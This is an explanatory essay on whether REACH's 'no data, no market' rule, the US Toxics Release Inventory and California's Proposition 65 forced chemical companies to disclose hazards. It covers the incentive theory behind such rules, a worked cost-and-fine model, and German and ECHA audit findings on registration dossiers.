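# Did "no data, no market" chemical rules force companies to disclose hazards?

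## What the three laws require and what counts as forcing disclosure

An information-forcing rule makes the party best placed to know about a hazard produce or reveal what it knows. Chemical law has three well-known examples. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, has since 2007 required companies to file safety data on the chemicals they make or import. The US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Congress created in 1986, is a public register in which industrial facilities report their toxic releases each year. Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm.

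All three laws respond to the fact that a manufacturer knows, or could find out, what its chemical does and where it goes, while regulators, customers and neighbours mostly cannot. REACH covers the hazards of a substance, the TRI covers the quantities that leave a site, and Proposition 65 covers the exposure of particular people to hazards already identified. Only REACH makes the right to sell depend on data. Whether such laws work now matters for AI too, because lawmakers are considering rules that would require developers to test their most capable models and hand over the results.

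### REACH: registration before sale

REACH stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. The opening article of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) makes manufacturers, importers and industrial users responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm to health or the environment. Where the law requires a substance to be registered, Article 5, headed "No data, no market", prohibits anyone from making it in the EU or putting it on the market there without registration. The law responded to a lack of hazard data on the vast majority of general industrial chemicals.

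The duty to register begins at one tonne a year, counted separately for each manufacturer or importer. Some substances are exempt at any volume. Polymers need no registration, though their building blocks may, and other laws cover uses in medicines and food. A company that needs a substance only for product research can submit a notification instead, which exempts it from registration for five years. For intermediates, which a plant makes only to turn into other substances, the company mostly submits the information it already has, provided that it keeps the substance under strict containment.

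Everyone else compiles a registration dossier, the file of safety data that goes to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). It identifies the substance, its uses and the hazards the company itself declares (self-classification). It also summarizes the evidence on each endpoint, meaning each property the company must assess, such as reproductive toxicity or breakdown in the environment. The full laboratory reports stay with their owners, though the registrant must possess them legitimately or have permission to refer to them. At 10 tonnes a year or more, the company must also submit a chemical safety report. Companies registering the same substance file the hazard data jointly through a lead registrant, but a company that objects to the cost, the loss of trade secrets or the lead's choice of studies may file separately if it explains why.

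Two duties run together in this file. Under Article 12 the European Parliament and Council require a company to submit all the relevant information on a substance's properties that is available to it, which is a duty to reveal. They also set a minimum that it must reach even if it knows nothing yet, which is a duty to produce. The minimum depends on the tonnage band, and the requirements accumulate from one band to the next. Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, went through the annexes of the law test by test to see how much hazard assessment the required data would allow. In condensed form, the bands as they described them look like this:

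| Tonnes a year, per company | Annex added | Main tests added | What the company needs at registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Acute oral toxicity, skin sensitisation, gene mutation in bacteria, short-term toxicity to algae and water fleas, ready biodegradability | Results or an adaptation |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | Skin and eye irritation, further mutation tests, acute toxicity to fish, 28-day repeated-dose study, screening for reproductive toxicity | Results or an adaptation |
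| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day study, developmental toxicity, effects on fertility over two generations, long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas, bioaccumulation | A testing proposal, if no data exist |
| 1,000 and over | X | Carcinogenicity, long-term effects on soil and sediment organisms, bird reproduction | A testing proposal, if no data exist |

Some details have changed since 2009 (for example, an extended one-generation study has replaced the two-generation one), but the requirements still depend on tonnage, which is a rough proxy for risk. Rudén and Hansson pointed out that a very toxic substance made in small amounts can do more damage than a mildly toxic one made in bulk. In their assessment, the data that REACH required could support a classification for reproductive toxicity only from 100 tonnes upwards, and one for carcinogenicity only from 1,000 tonnes. Substances that were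 on the market before REACH needed no toxicity tests between 1 and 10 tonnes, unless a prediction or other evidence indicated that they were likely to be hazardous.

As the last column of the table shows, a company without data for a test in Annexes IX and X files a proposal to test, and it may not begin the test until ECHA has decided on the proposal. This rule is meant to spare animals. ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022) explains that when a proposal involves vertebrates, the agency publishes the name of the substance and the endpoint, gives outsiders 45 days to send in existing studies, and only then decides whether and how the test should go ahead. The company may sell the substance in the meantime, so it can enter the market with only a plan for getting data from the longest and most expensive studies, which are also the ones that bear on cancer and reproduction.

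### Adaptations and read-across

A company can also meet a requirement through an adaptation, which is a permitted substitute for the standard test or a justified omission of it. Each endpoint has its own rules for adaptations, and Annex XI adds general ones. A company may rely on old studies, computer models that predict toxicity from molecular structure, tests on cell cultures, or several weak sources that together support the same conclusion. It may omit a test if the test is physically impossible to perform on the substance or, for some of the longer studies, if the way the substance is used keeps people from being exposed to it.

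Read-across is the adaptation that predicts a chemical's hazards from tests on a similar chemical. Suppose substance A has a good 90-day study and substance B differs from A by one carbon atom in a side chain. The registrant of B may argue that the body absorbs and breaks down both substances the same way, so A's results hold for B. The burden of proof is on the registrant, and ECHA expects it to show that the borrowed study covers the key parameters of the missing one, lasted at least about as long, and gave results good enough to classify B and assess its risks. ECHA also looks at impurities, since B may contain some that A does not.

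The legislators wanted companies to use these adaptations, so they aren't loopholes in the ordinary sense. Article 13 requires companies to generate information on human toxicity without vertebrate tests whenever possible. But a company has more influence over the conclusion of a read-across argument, which relies on similarity between substances, than over the result of a laboratory study that follows a standard protocol. Someone with the right training also has to read the argument to tell whether it holds.

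### The completeness check and the compliance check

ECHA checks dossiers in two separate ways. The completeness check covers every dossier on submission, normally within three weeks. ECHA checks only that every required part is present, because Article 20 excludes any assessment of "the quality or the adequacy of any data or justifications submitted". If the agency raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production or import. Companies submitted 20,723 dossiers by the first registration deadline, and ECHA (2011) reported that 20,175 of them, or 97%, had received registration numbers.

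That check was largely automatic, and ECHA later tightened it. In 2016, according to the Food Packaging Forum, the agency announced that staff would manually verify what software could not, and that it would recheck dossiers already in its database. A company that failed to fill a gap in time would lose its registration, and with it access to the market. Under ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024), a dossier is incomplete if it gives the chemical's name as "not available", omits a test for a reason the law does not allow, or claims a test was technically impossible without naming the method tried and the property that prevented it. These checks would stop a company from filing an empty form, but staff still do not judge whether the studies are any good.

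Article 41 empowers ECHA to run a compliance check on any registration at any time, examining whether the information meets the legal requirements and whether any adaptations comply with the rules for them. If data are missing, the agency has 12 months to prepare a draft decision ordering the company to provide them. The company can comment on the draft, national authorities can propose amendments, and the company can appeal against the final decision. The company must then submit the data by a set deadline, and member states are responsible for enforcement. The registration stays valid throughout this process.

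Most dossiers never reach this stage. The law at first required ECHA to check at least 5% of them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum to 20%, to be reached by the end of 2023 for registrations of 100 tonnes or more and by the end of 2027 for smaller ones. The Commission said it did this because a significant number of dossiers were probably non-compliant. In *REACH Compliance*, German government auditors Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) judged that at least 24% of endpoint entries in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band failed. ECHA checked about 15,000 registrations between 2009 and 2023, or 21% of full registrations and around 30% of those at 100 tonnes or more, according to agency figures reported by the legal news service JD Supra in February 2024.

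When ECHA checks a dossier, it may examine only certain parts. In practice, as the trade article *ECHA compliance checks on REACH dossiers* explains, it concentrates on eight endpoints, including carcinogenicity, damage to genes, reproductive and developmental toxicity, and bioaccumulation. This is a sensible use of limited staff, because these properties mark a substance as one of concern. But because the checks can be partial, "21% checked" is an upper bound on how much of the material anyone outside industry has scrutinised through them.

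### The Toxics Release Inventory: yearly reports of quantities

Under the TRI, a facility reports on what it did the previous year and needs no approval to continue. Facilities in certain industries must report if they have the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and exceed a yearly threshold for a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) if the facility manufactures or processes the substance, and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way, such as to clean metal. The thresholds are much lower for a few persistent substances, such as mercury.

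By 1 July each facility reports how much of each chemical went into air, water and land, how much it sent elsewhere as waste, and how it treated or recycled the rest. The statute lets it use monitoring data that it collects under other laws or, where none are readily available, reasonable estimates, so it does not have to measure anything specifically for the report. A common method is the mass balance, in which the plant subtracts what left in products and waste drums from what it bought and assumes that the remainder evaporated.

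The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the register, checks reports for mistakes. *TRI Connections* describes a round of calls each summer to facilities with very large releases or sudden changes, and another in spring, when staff compare the reports with what the same facilities told other programmes. They query, for example, a plant that stores large amounts of a volatile chemical but reports hardly any emissions to air. In the data for 2023 they found almost 2,000 potential problems, and facilities responded with about 1,000 revised or late reports. Most REACH dossiers are checked less systematically. However, the EPA's checks compare reported figures with each other, and when both figures come from the same estimate, their agreement is little evidence that they are correct.

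A plant reports how much of each listed chemical it releases. A reader can learn that it released 40,000 pounds of a solvent into the air of a named town, which was often impossible to find out before 1986. The report contains no new toxicology. EPA lists chemicals based on what scientists already know about them. A pound of one may be thousands of times as dangerous as a pound of another. The agency calculates risk-screening scores to help account for this difference, but the toxicity values it uses have to come from studies done elsewhere.

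### Proposition 65: warnings about known hazards

Proposition 65 starts with a list of chemicals. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment adds a chemical if another recognised body or one of the office's own expert committees has identified it as a carcinogen or reproductive toxicant. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, count more than 950 chemicals on the list. Most were listed on the basis of other bodies' findings, but for 111 the state made either the whole finding or the finding of reproductive harm. The phrase on the warning labels, "known to the State of California", covers many substances proven harmful only in animals.

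From one year after the state lists a chemical, businesses with ten or more employees must give a clear warning before they expose anyone to it, whether through a product, a workplace or a car park. They are exempt if the exposure is below a threshold. For carcinogens, the threshold is the level at which lifetime exposure would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people. For reproductive toxicants, it is one-thousandth of the dose that has no observed effect in studies. The state has used these formulas to set specific "safe harbour" levels for only about 300 chemicals. For the others, the parties may end up in court with rival experts, where the business must prove that its exposure is below the threshold.

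Enforcement is mostly private. Anyone may sue a business after giving it 60 days' notice of an alleged violation, provided no public prosecutor is pursuing the case. The notice must include a certificate that a person with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts. Penalties run up to $2,500 per violation. A successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty and can recover legal fees. Polsky and Schwarzman cite more than 22,000 such notices and more than 5,000 suits, only hundreds of which were brought by public prosecutors.

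The law pressures companies to find out whether a listed chemical is in their product and how much of it reaches people. It does not pressure them to find out whether an unlisted chemical is dangerous, and arguably discourages it, since a bad result may lead to a listing. Companies can also comply cheaply without learning anything, by printing the warning and not measuring exposure at all.

### Five tests

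Polsky and Schwarzman describe REACH as primarily a "pre-market approval law" and Proposition 65 as a post-market one. The contrast in timing is right, but "approval" is too strong a word for registration. An approving authority judges the evidence and then lets the product through, as happens with medicines. Under REACH, ECHA confirms that the evidence is there, the product goes through, and a judgement on the evidence may follow years later or not at all. (Authorisation, a separate part of REACH for a short list of especially dangerous substances, is closer to the usual meaning.)

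So a dossier, a release report or a warning label is weak evidence that a law has forced anything out. Five questions separate the ways in which it can succeed or fail:

1. Was information produced? A new study counts, and so does an old one that a company had kept to itself. A repackaged public study does not.
2. Was it accurate?
3. Did it cover the hazards that mattered, or only those that were cheap to test and easy to report?
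4. Could outsiders use it? This depends on publication, on enough detail to check a claim, and on a form that people without a toxicology department can understand.
5. Did anyone act on it, by changing a product, a process, a purchase or a rule?

A good answer to one of these five questions is little evidence of a good answer to the next. The completeness check ensures that nothing is missing from the file but does not test its accuracy. A TRI report can be accurate to the pound and still omit the chemical that is making people ill, because that chemical is not on the list. Action is the hardest of the five to interpret. A firm may drop a solvent because its customers read a warning, but it may also drop it to avoid printing one, in which case the law has worked without informing the public. The firm may also switch to a substitute that nobody has tested.

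### One solvent under three laws

Norvane is an invented degreasing solvent. Ordinary handling irritates the skin slightly and has no other noticeable effect. Repeated exposure during pregnancy damages the foetus, but nobody knows this yet.

A German company makes 80 tonnes of norvane a year. Its REACH dossier has to cover Annexes VII and VIII, so the company reports the irritation, the low acute toxicity and the negative mutation tests. It also reports a screening study for reproductive toxicity, which counts litters and surviving pups but leaves out the close examination of foetal organs and skeletons that a full developmental study includes. Norvane passes the screening study, so the dossier is complete and accurate but misses the main hazard. A compliance check would not help much, because ECHA can demand the full study at this tonnage only if an earlier result gives cause for it. A second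 company making another 80 tonnes would not trigger further testing either, because each company counts only its own volume.

Then the German company's output doubles to 160 tonnes, and developmental toxicity becomes a required endpoint. Suppose the company proposes the test. ECHA publishes the proposal, waits for comments and approves a design. The company keeps selling norvane while the laboratory works, and the study finds the damage. The company must then update its dossier and classify norvane as toxic to reproduction, and ECHA publishes the main findings. This is the outcome REACH's drafters hoped for. But the company could instead file a read-across argument from a close chemical relative of norvane that has a clean developmental study. If the argument is properly laid out, the dossier also passes the completeness check. The error is found only if ECHA selects the dossier, examines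 that endpoint and rejects the reasoning.

A metal-parts plant in Ohio uses 60,000 pounds of norvane a year. It reports nothing until EPA puts the solvent on the TRI list. Then it calculates its air emissions by mass balance. It bought 60,000 pounds and sent away 20,000 as waste, so it reports that 40,000 pounds went into the air. Neighbours can look up that number. If the plant had entered 400 pounds by mistake, EPA might well catch the error when it compares stocks of volatile chemicals with reported emissions. A pregnant woman next door could not learn from either figure what the vapour does or how much of it she breathes.

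A Californian firm that sells norvane in spray cans doesn't have to warn its customers either until the state lists the chemical, and the state needs a study to base the listing on. Suppose the European study exists and shows no effect in rats at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. That equals 3,000 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person, and the warning threshold is a thousandth of that, or 3 milligrams a day. If a user takes in more, the firm can print a warning, reformulate the spray, or wait for a 60-day notice. If the German manufacturer chose the read-across argument instead, and nobody else ran the test, California has no study to base a listing on, and the can carries no warning.

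## Why companies leave hazards untested, in theory

At 160 tonnes a year, the maker of norvane could run a developmental study or file a read-across argument instead. A well-known economic argument implies that the public needn't worry much about this choice, because a company with a safe product will want to prove it's safe, and buyers will assume the worst about any company that doesn't offer proof.

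In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers would reveal the quality of their goods without being forced to. Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, and buyers pay €1 for each point of quality they expect. Every seller knows the quality of its own goods and can prove it at no cost. If all ten stay silent, buyers expect average quality and pay €5.50. The seller with quality 10 does better by proving it and charging €10. That lowers the average among the silent sellers to 5, so the seller with quality 9 proves its quality too, then the one with 8, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves buyers knowing the quality of every seller's goods without any disclosure law.

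Voluntary disclosure works only if the seller knows the product's quality, buyers know that the seller knows, the seller can prove it cheaply and credibly, and buyers understand the evidence. Someone selling a used car with a recent inspection report comes close to meeting these conditions. A chemical manufacturer usually doesn't, because it may never have tested its product and its customers can't tell whether it has.

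### Why silence gives so little away

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 chemicals are hazardous, and each chemical has a different manufacturer. If every manufacturer has tested its chemical, and those with clean results publish them, the 200 silent manufacturers are all hiding a hazard. Now suppose that only 100 have tested. Of these, 80 publish clean results and 20 hide bad ones, while the other 900 have nothing to publish. Of the 920 silent manufacturers, 200 sell a hazardous chemical, so a customer would put the chance that a silent manufacturer's chemical is hazardous at 22%, compared with 20% for all chemicals. If 900 had tested, that chance would be 71%.

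Companies that know about a hazard are therefore safest when most other companies know nothing, and for a long time most knew nothing. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) cites a 1984 count by the US National Research Council in which more than 38,000 toxic substances in commerce, or 80% of the total, had no toxicity tests. In the late 1990s, estimates of the share of the highest-volume chemicals that lacked basic safety data ranged from a third, according to the manufacturers' trade association, to 71%, according to the Environmental Defense Fund.

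Even manufacturers that expect good results have little to gain from testing their chemicals, so most don't test to make their products stand out. *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (Lyndon 1989) gives three reasons, which Wagner extends from manufacturers to polluters. First, long-term studies are expensive and may be inconclusive. Second, customers cannot easily check or compare the results, and they discount what sellers say about the safety of their own products. Few would choose a floor cleaner because it passed a cancer test in rats. Third, a clean study rules out only a few kinds of harm under one set of conditions, whereas tumours in rats damage a product's prospects even if nobody is sure what they mean for humans.

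Liability gives companies a further reason to avoid testing. In an American injury suit, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the product caused the harm, and the company's own research may be the best evidence available. Regulators also often need evidence of harm before they can restrict anything. Wagner gives tampons as an example. Johnson & Johnson received 150 serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980, but a California court found that by the time of trial the company had not studied whether tampon use was related to vaginal infection. When toxic shock syndrome cases multiplied in 1980, the federal Center for Disease Control asked the manufacturers for safety research and got almost none. It then ran its own study, which identified the cause within three to four weeks.

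Ignorance can also backfire. Merrell Dow did very little safety testing on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and according to Wagner this led to early liability, even though later research found that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if ever. Wagner's cases show that some companies choose not to know about hazards, but they are poor evidence of how many do, because they come largely from litigation, which over-represents companies whose ignorance hurt them or others. A company that ran a test, disliked the result and quietly dropped the product leaves no court record.

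A law that only makes companies disclose what they know can discourage testing, since a company can avoid the duty by not finding out. US law already required companies to report adverse effects in some circumstances when Wagner wrote, but companies cannot report the results of studies that nobody has run. This is the argument for combining a duty to disclose with a minimum set of tests, as REACH does.

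### Rules that make silence expensive

Wagner proposes different remedies for different kinds of information. Regulators should require a test when they can specify it so precisely that the company has little room to influence the result. Government or independent academic scientists should do basic research, which can't be specified this way, perhaps funded by a fee on the companies concerned. (Lyndon had proposed a tax on producers of toxic substances for this purpose.) In intermediate cases, the company knows so much more than the regulator that the regulator can't write a good test requirement. Wagner would then have the regulator assume the worst about a product or factory and relax the restrictions only if the company produces credible evidence that the harm is smaller.

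The idea comes from contract law. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used the term "penalty default" for a rule that applies unless the parties to a contract agree otherwise, and that at least one of them would dislike. Their main example was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a miller sued a carrier for the profits lost while a replacement crankshaft was late. The court refused to award them because the carrier had not known that so much depended on the delivery. Under this rule, a miller who could suffer unusually large losses has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

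Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applies the same reasoning to regulation and treats Proposition 65 as the model case. A factory that has to warn the people it exposes may not know who they are or whether a newspaper notice will satisfy a jury, and Polsky and Schwarzman describe the law's burdens of proof as favouring plaintiffs. A company that stays below a safe harbour level avoids this uncertainty, so it has a reason to give the state the toxicity and exposure data needed to set one, whereas an ordinary pollution law would give it a reason to withhold them. California published 282 such levels in less than five years, according to David Roe, who is not a neutral source because he helped write the law, though the levels themselves are a matter of public record.

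One way such a rule can fail is by setting too mild a default. Wagner warns that if the regulator assumes a worst case that is less bad than the truth, the company does best to accept that assumption and say nothing. Proposition 65 has the same weakness because its printed warnings are cheap.

The other weakness is enforcement. The US Endangered Species Act prohibits landowners from damaging the habitat of protected animals, but since 1982 an owner has been able to get a permit by submitting an acceptable conservation plan, including detailed information about the land and its wildlife. For years few owners did so. Karkkainen attributes this to the cost of the plans, the uncertainty of getting a permit and the good chance that a violation would go unnoticed. In the 1990s the government extended protection to a songbird whose habitat covered valuable building land in southern California, and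 the threat of enforcement became credible. By September 2001 landowners and officials across the country had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. Officials were also promoting the plans energetically, so the threat may not fully explain the increase.

A penalty default, which penalizes silence, leads a company to disclose only what it must to escape the penalty. "No data, no market" looks like an extremely harsh one, since a company that submits no data cannot sell at all. But a company needs only a complete dossier to enter the market, so the incentive to supply good data has to come from what happens after it enters.

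### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a company must cover an endpoint for which it has no data. A proper test costs €0.4m and has a 20% chance of revealing a hazard that would cost the company €5m in sales. Testing therefore costs €0.4m plus 20% of €5m, or €1.4m on average. The company could instead file a weak read-across argument for €0.05m. ECHA audits 20% of filings, always recognises a weak one, and then orders the company to do the test but doesn't fine it. Filing the weak argument therefore costs €0.05m plus 20% of €1.4m, or €0.33m on average, which is less than a quarter of the cost of testing.

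In symbols, let *T* be the cost of the test, *h* the chance that it reveals a hazard, *L* the loss if it does, *W* the cost of the weak filing, *a* the chance of an audit and *F* the fine for failing one. Honest testing costs *C* = *T* + *hL*, and the weak filing costs *W* + *a*(*C* + *F*). The two are equal when

*F* = (*C* − *W*)/*a* − *C*

With the figures above, the fine has to be (1.4 − 0.05)/0.2 − 1.4, or €5.35m. Without a fine, ECHA would have to audit about 96% of filings.

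| Share of filings audited | Average cost of a weak filing, without a fine | Fine that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.12m | €25.6m |
| 20% | €0.33m | €5.35m |
| 50% | €0.75m | €1.3m |
| 96% | €1.39m | Less than €0.01m |

The first two shares match the legal minimums for compliance checks before and after the 2020 reform. However, auditors may miss a weak argument. If they recognise only half of the weak filings they examine, a 20% audit rate catches only as many as a 10% rate would if they recognised them all, and the necessary fine rises to €12.1m.

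Of the €1.4m cost of honest testing, €1m comes from the possible bad news. A government subsidy that paid for the test but left the choice to the company would therefore change little, because testing would still cost the company €1m on average, against €0.25m for the weak filing. It would help more if somebody else decided whether to run the test, as when a public laboratory does the work.

The incentive not to test is also strongest for the chemicals most likely to be hazardous. Suppose the company's own chemists put the chance of a hazard at 60%. Honest testing then costs €3.4m on average and the weak filing €0.73m, so the company saves €2.67m by not testing. A company that puts the chance at 2% saves only €0.35m. The €5.35m fine would deter the company with the 2% estimate, but deterring the one with the 60% estimate would take a fine of €13.35m. Among 100 chemicals with the original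 20% chance, 20 are hazardous on average. If all 100 companies choose the weak filing, random audits uncover four of these and miss 16.

The formula leaves out reputation, delay, injury claims and conscience. If customers would take €1m of business elsewhere after a failed audit, the official fine can be €1m lower with the same deterrent effect. Delay favours the weak filing, because a company that has to test six years later keeps its sales in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5%, postponing the cost by six years reduces the average cost of the weak filing from €0.33m to about €0.26m. Injury claims from people exposed in those years could outweigh that saving. Many toxicologists would also refuse to sign an argument they thought was bad.

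The formula also does not account for honest error. A company may sincerely believe a read-across argument that ECHA rejects, and ECHA may be wrong to reject it. Suppose auditors wrongly reject one in ten sound arguments. With a 20% audit rate and a €5.35m fine, a company with a harmless chemical and a sound argument would lose an average of €0.115m to fines and needless tests, more than twice the cost of the filing. Some companies would respond with unnecessary animal tests, which the law tries to prevent. High fines make more sense for false statements and unexplained gaps than for disputed scientific judgements.

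### Predictions

If these incentives shape what companies do, most dossiers should be complete, but many should contain weak evidence. Weak evidence should be most common where tests are expensive and a bad result would hurt sales, as with reproductive toxicity, and rarer for hazards like skin irritation. Inexperience would also produce bad dossiers, especially in the early years of a complicated law, but it should also lead some companies to run tests they didn't need or declare hazards their chemicals didn't have. If the errors mostly save money and make the chemical look safer, incentives are the better explanation.

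Dossiers should also improve after audits. Improvement among audited companies is only weak evidence for the theory, because ECHA has ordered them to supply the missing data. It would be stronger evidence if companies not yet audited improved their dossiers when audits became more frequent or penalties rose. If those companies improved their dossiers just as much after ECHA published clearer guidance, with no change in enforcement, ignorance of the rules was probably a large part of the problem.

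Finally, companies have an incentive to stay below the tonnage thresholds. A company that sells 105 tonnes a year at a profit of €5,000 a tonne would face the €1.4m test above because it exceeds 100 tonnes. Cutting sales to 99 tonnes would avoid the test and lose it €30,000 a year in profit, or €0.3m over ten years. More companies should therefore register just below 100 tonnes than just above it.

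American federal agencies respond to a threshold in a similar way. They must write a long environmental impact statement for any project that would significantly affect the environment, and Karkkainen describes how they often add protective measures until the expected effects no longer count as significant. The public loses some information, but the environment may benefit because the threshold is based on harm. Tonnage is a much cruder measure of harm. The company that cuts its sales from 105 to 99 tonnes puts about 6% less of its chemical on the market and no longer has to propose the 90-day and developmental studies.

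## Official audits of the safety files submitted under REACH

Officials have read enough dossiers to test the theory's prediction that complete files often contain weak evidence. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) audited nearly 4,000 on behalf of the German Environment Agency, and ECHA has run compliance checks since 2009. The German audits are a better guide to how common the problems are, because BfR did not choose dossiers that looked suspicious. ECHA's checks are more thorough, but since 2015 it has mostly checked dossiers in which it already suspected a gap.

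### The German audits

BfR checked the files in three stages. In the screening, its staff looked for a study of each endpoint that followed the standard test guideline and used the registered substance itself. If they found none, they noted whether the company had filed an adaptation instead. In the formal check, they compared read-across arguments, computer predictions and most omitted tests with the legal conditions for each. The refined check covered adaptations that take more reading, such as "weight of evidence" arguments, which combine several weak sources. BfR rated each endpoint as compliant, non-compliant or, if it could not decide within the limits of the project, "complex".

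Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) wrote the first report in the series, a screening of substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. They could evaluate 1,814 of the 1,932 dossiers they included. They found 58% non-compliant because at least one endpoint failed, and left 42% undecided. One dossier passed on every endpoint. Most of the non-compliant dossiers failed on only one or two endpoints. Often the company had tested a material that did not match the substance it was registering, or the laboratory had not followed the appropriate guideline.

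At the screening stage, one read-across argument was enough to move an otherwise flawless dossier into the undecided group. The fact that only one dossier passed therefore shows how heavily companies relied on adaptations, but very little about how many companies broke the law. In 2018 the BfR team went back to the 1,814 dossiers to examine the adaptations that the screening had left open.

Oertel and colleagues then applied all three stages to the next tonnage band, 100 to 1,000 tonnes. They screened 2,053 dossiers and drew a random sample of 500 for the formal and refined checks. The results, averaged over eight endpoints, changed a good deal between the stages:

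| | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| After screening (2,053 dossiers) | 24% | 8% | 67% |
| After all three stages (500 dossiers) | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Reading the adaptations tripled the failure rate. Auditors who stopped after the screening would have missed about two-thirds of the failures.

An entry could pass the screening without containing a test result. Of the 24% of entries that passed, half had a standard guideline study of the substance, a third needed no test (for example, because the substance was inorganic), and the rest contained only a proposal to test. Across all entries, fewer than one in eight relied mainly on an accepted guideline study of the registered substance, while 57% relied on an adaptation.

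Read-across was the most common adaptation. BfR accepted 61% of the read-across entries, rejected 17% and left 21% open. The rejected entries lacked a sufficient explanation of why the two substances were alike, or relied on an inadequate study. BfR accepted only 28% of the weight-of-evidence arguments, rejected 24% and left 48% open, mostly because the underlying studies were non-standard or contradicted each other.

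Oertel and colleagues checked whether adaptations met the formal requirements, and did not judge their scientific quality. Their audit would have counted a read-across argument for norvane as compliant if it was properly laid out and cited a good study of its close relative, even though its conclusion was wrong. The 24% of entries found deficient is therefore a minimum. The figure would be 35% if the undecided entries failed as often as the decided ones, and 55% if they all failed. The undecided entries may well fail more often than the decided ones, since they include those with the least conventional evidence.

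Ecotoxicity had the highest confirmed failure rate, at 46%, and reproductive toxicity the lowest, at 9%. The theory would predict more failures on reproductive toxicity, where companies have perhaps the strongest reason to avoid a test. Confusion probably explains some of the ecotoxicity failures, because the tests a company needs depend on physical properties such as how well the substance dissolves in water. Oertel and colleagues urged companies to review this part of their dossiers first. For reproductive toxicity, BfR left 76% of entries undecided and found only 14% compliant, so the German audits provide very little evidence of how often companies met the requirements.

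### The claim that a third of chemicals are illegal

BfR's averages count endpoint entries, not chemicals. They therefore don't establish that a third of chemicals on the European market are illegal, which is how environmental campaigners summed up the German findings. For example, if ten dossiers have eight endpoints each and 19 of the 80 entries fail, the failure rate is 24%, but the failures could all be in three dossiers or spread across all ten.

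Because 46% of dossiers failed on ecotoxicity, Oertel and colleagues could conclude that at least 46% failed on something. If failures on different endpoints were independent, around 90% of dossiers would have at least one. The true share is probably in between, because a company that is careless on one endpoint is likely to be careless on others. "A third" is therefore too low for the share of dossiers with a defect. It is higher than the 24% of entries that BfR confirmed as defective in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band, but it could still turn out to be right for that band.

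The word "illegal" is harder to defend, because BfR has no power to decide whether a registration is lawful, and a registration remains valid unless ECHA revokes it. Oertel and colleagues warned that their categories do not correspond to the outcome of an official compliance check. Still, a company with a deficient dossier has not met its duty to supply information, and Article 5 can be read as requiring a registration that satisfies the law's other provisions. The defects also vary in importance. A missing developmental study could leave a serious hazard undetected, whereas a badly documented computer prediction may still be correct.

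A gap in a file leaves it uncertain whether the chemical is safe, and REACH requires the company to close that gap. Industry can fairly reply that a gap doesn't make a chemical dangerous. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, responded in June 2019 with a programme in which member companies pledged to re-examine their dossiers over several years and improve them where necessary, which suggests that they weren't confident their files were already sound.

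### ECHA's compliance checks

ECHA's own numbers look worse than BfR's. According to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014), the agency had by then checked 1,348 dossiers and had to take action on 888 (66%). In 2016, 168 of 184 checks (91%) led to a draft decision demanding more information, according to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2016* (2017). The law firm Kennedys puts the share at 81% for 2019 and 88% for 2020 in its *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*.

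These figures don't show that dossiers got worse after 2013. By 2016 ECHA was using software to search all registered substances for signs of serious hazards and wide exposure. Staff then reviewed the results by hand and prioritised dossiers that lacked standard information. That year they examined almost 290 candidates and took about 130 forward, in addition to the dossiers already due for a wider evaluation of the substance. ECHA commented that the 91% "merely reflects the effectiveness of the screening and selection of dossiers".

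Screening dossiers before inspection can greatly raise the deficiency rate that inspectors find. As an invented example, suppose half of 1,000 dossiers are deficient, and a screening method flags 80% of the deficient ones and 10% of the sound ones. Inspectors who opened all the flagged dossiers would see 400 deficient ones and 50 sound ones, a deficiency rate of 89%, compared with 50% among all dossiers.

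However, in ECHA's early data, dossiers chosen at random needed action slightly more often than those chosen in other ways. Of the 175 random dossiers checked by the end of 2013, 122 (70%) needed action, compared with 65% of the others. This is probably because ECHA read the random dossiers from end to end, while many of the other checks covered one endpoint or one type of problem. Choosing suspicious dossiers raises the failure rate, but reading only part of each one lowers it, and in those years the two effects roughly cancelled out.

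The random sample is small, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and consists of early registrations. A dossier could also fail because its description of the substance was unclear, which BfR did not count as a separate endpoint. Still, 70% is reasonably consistent with BfR's 58% for high-volume substances, since BfR left the other 42% undecided. It seems safe to say that more than half of the high-volume dossiers from REACH's first decade had at least one significant defect.

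CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, a summary by a consultancy, lists 214 compliance checks in 2025, 190 of them full and 24 targeted, and 208 decisions requesting data. The decisions and the checks mostly concern different dossiers, so dividing one by the other, which gives 97%, does not yield a failure rate. In 2016, for example, most of the final decisions came from drafts of the year before. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* also reports 208 decisions for 2024, but 313 checks, so the same division would give 66%.

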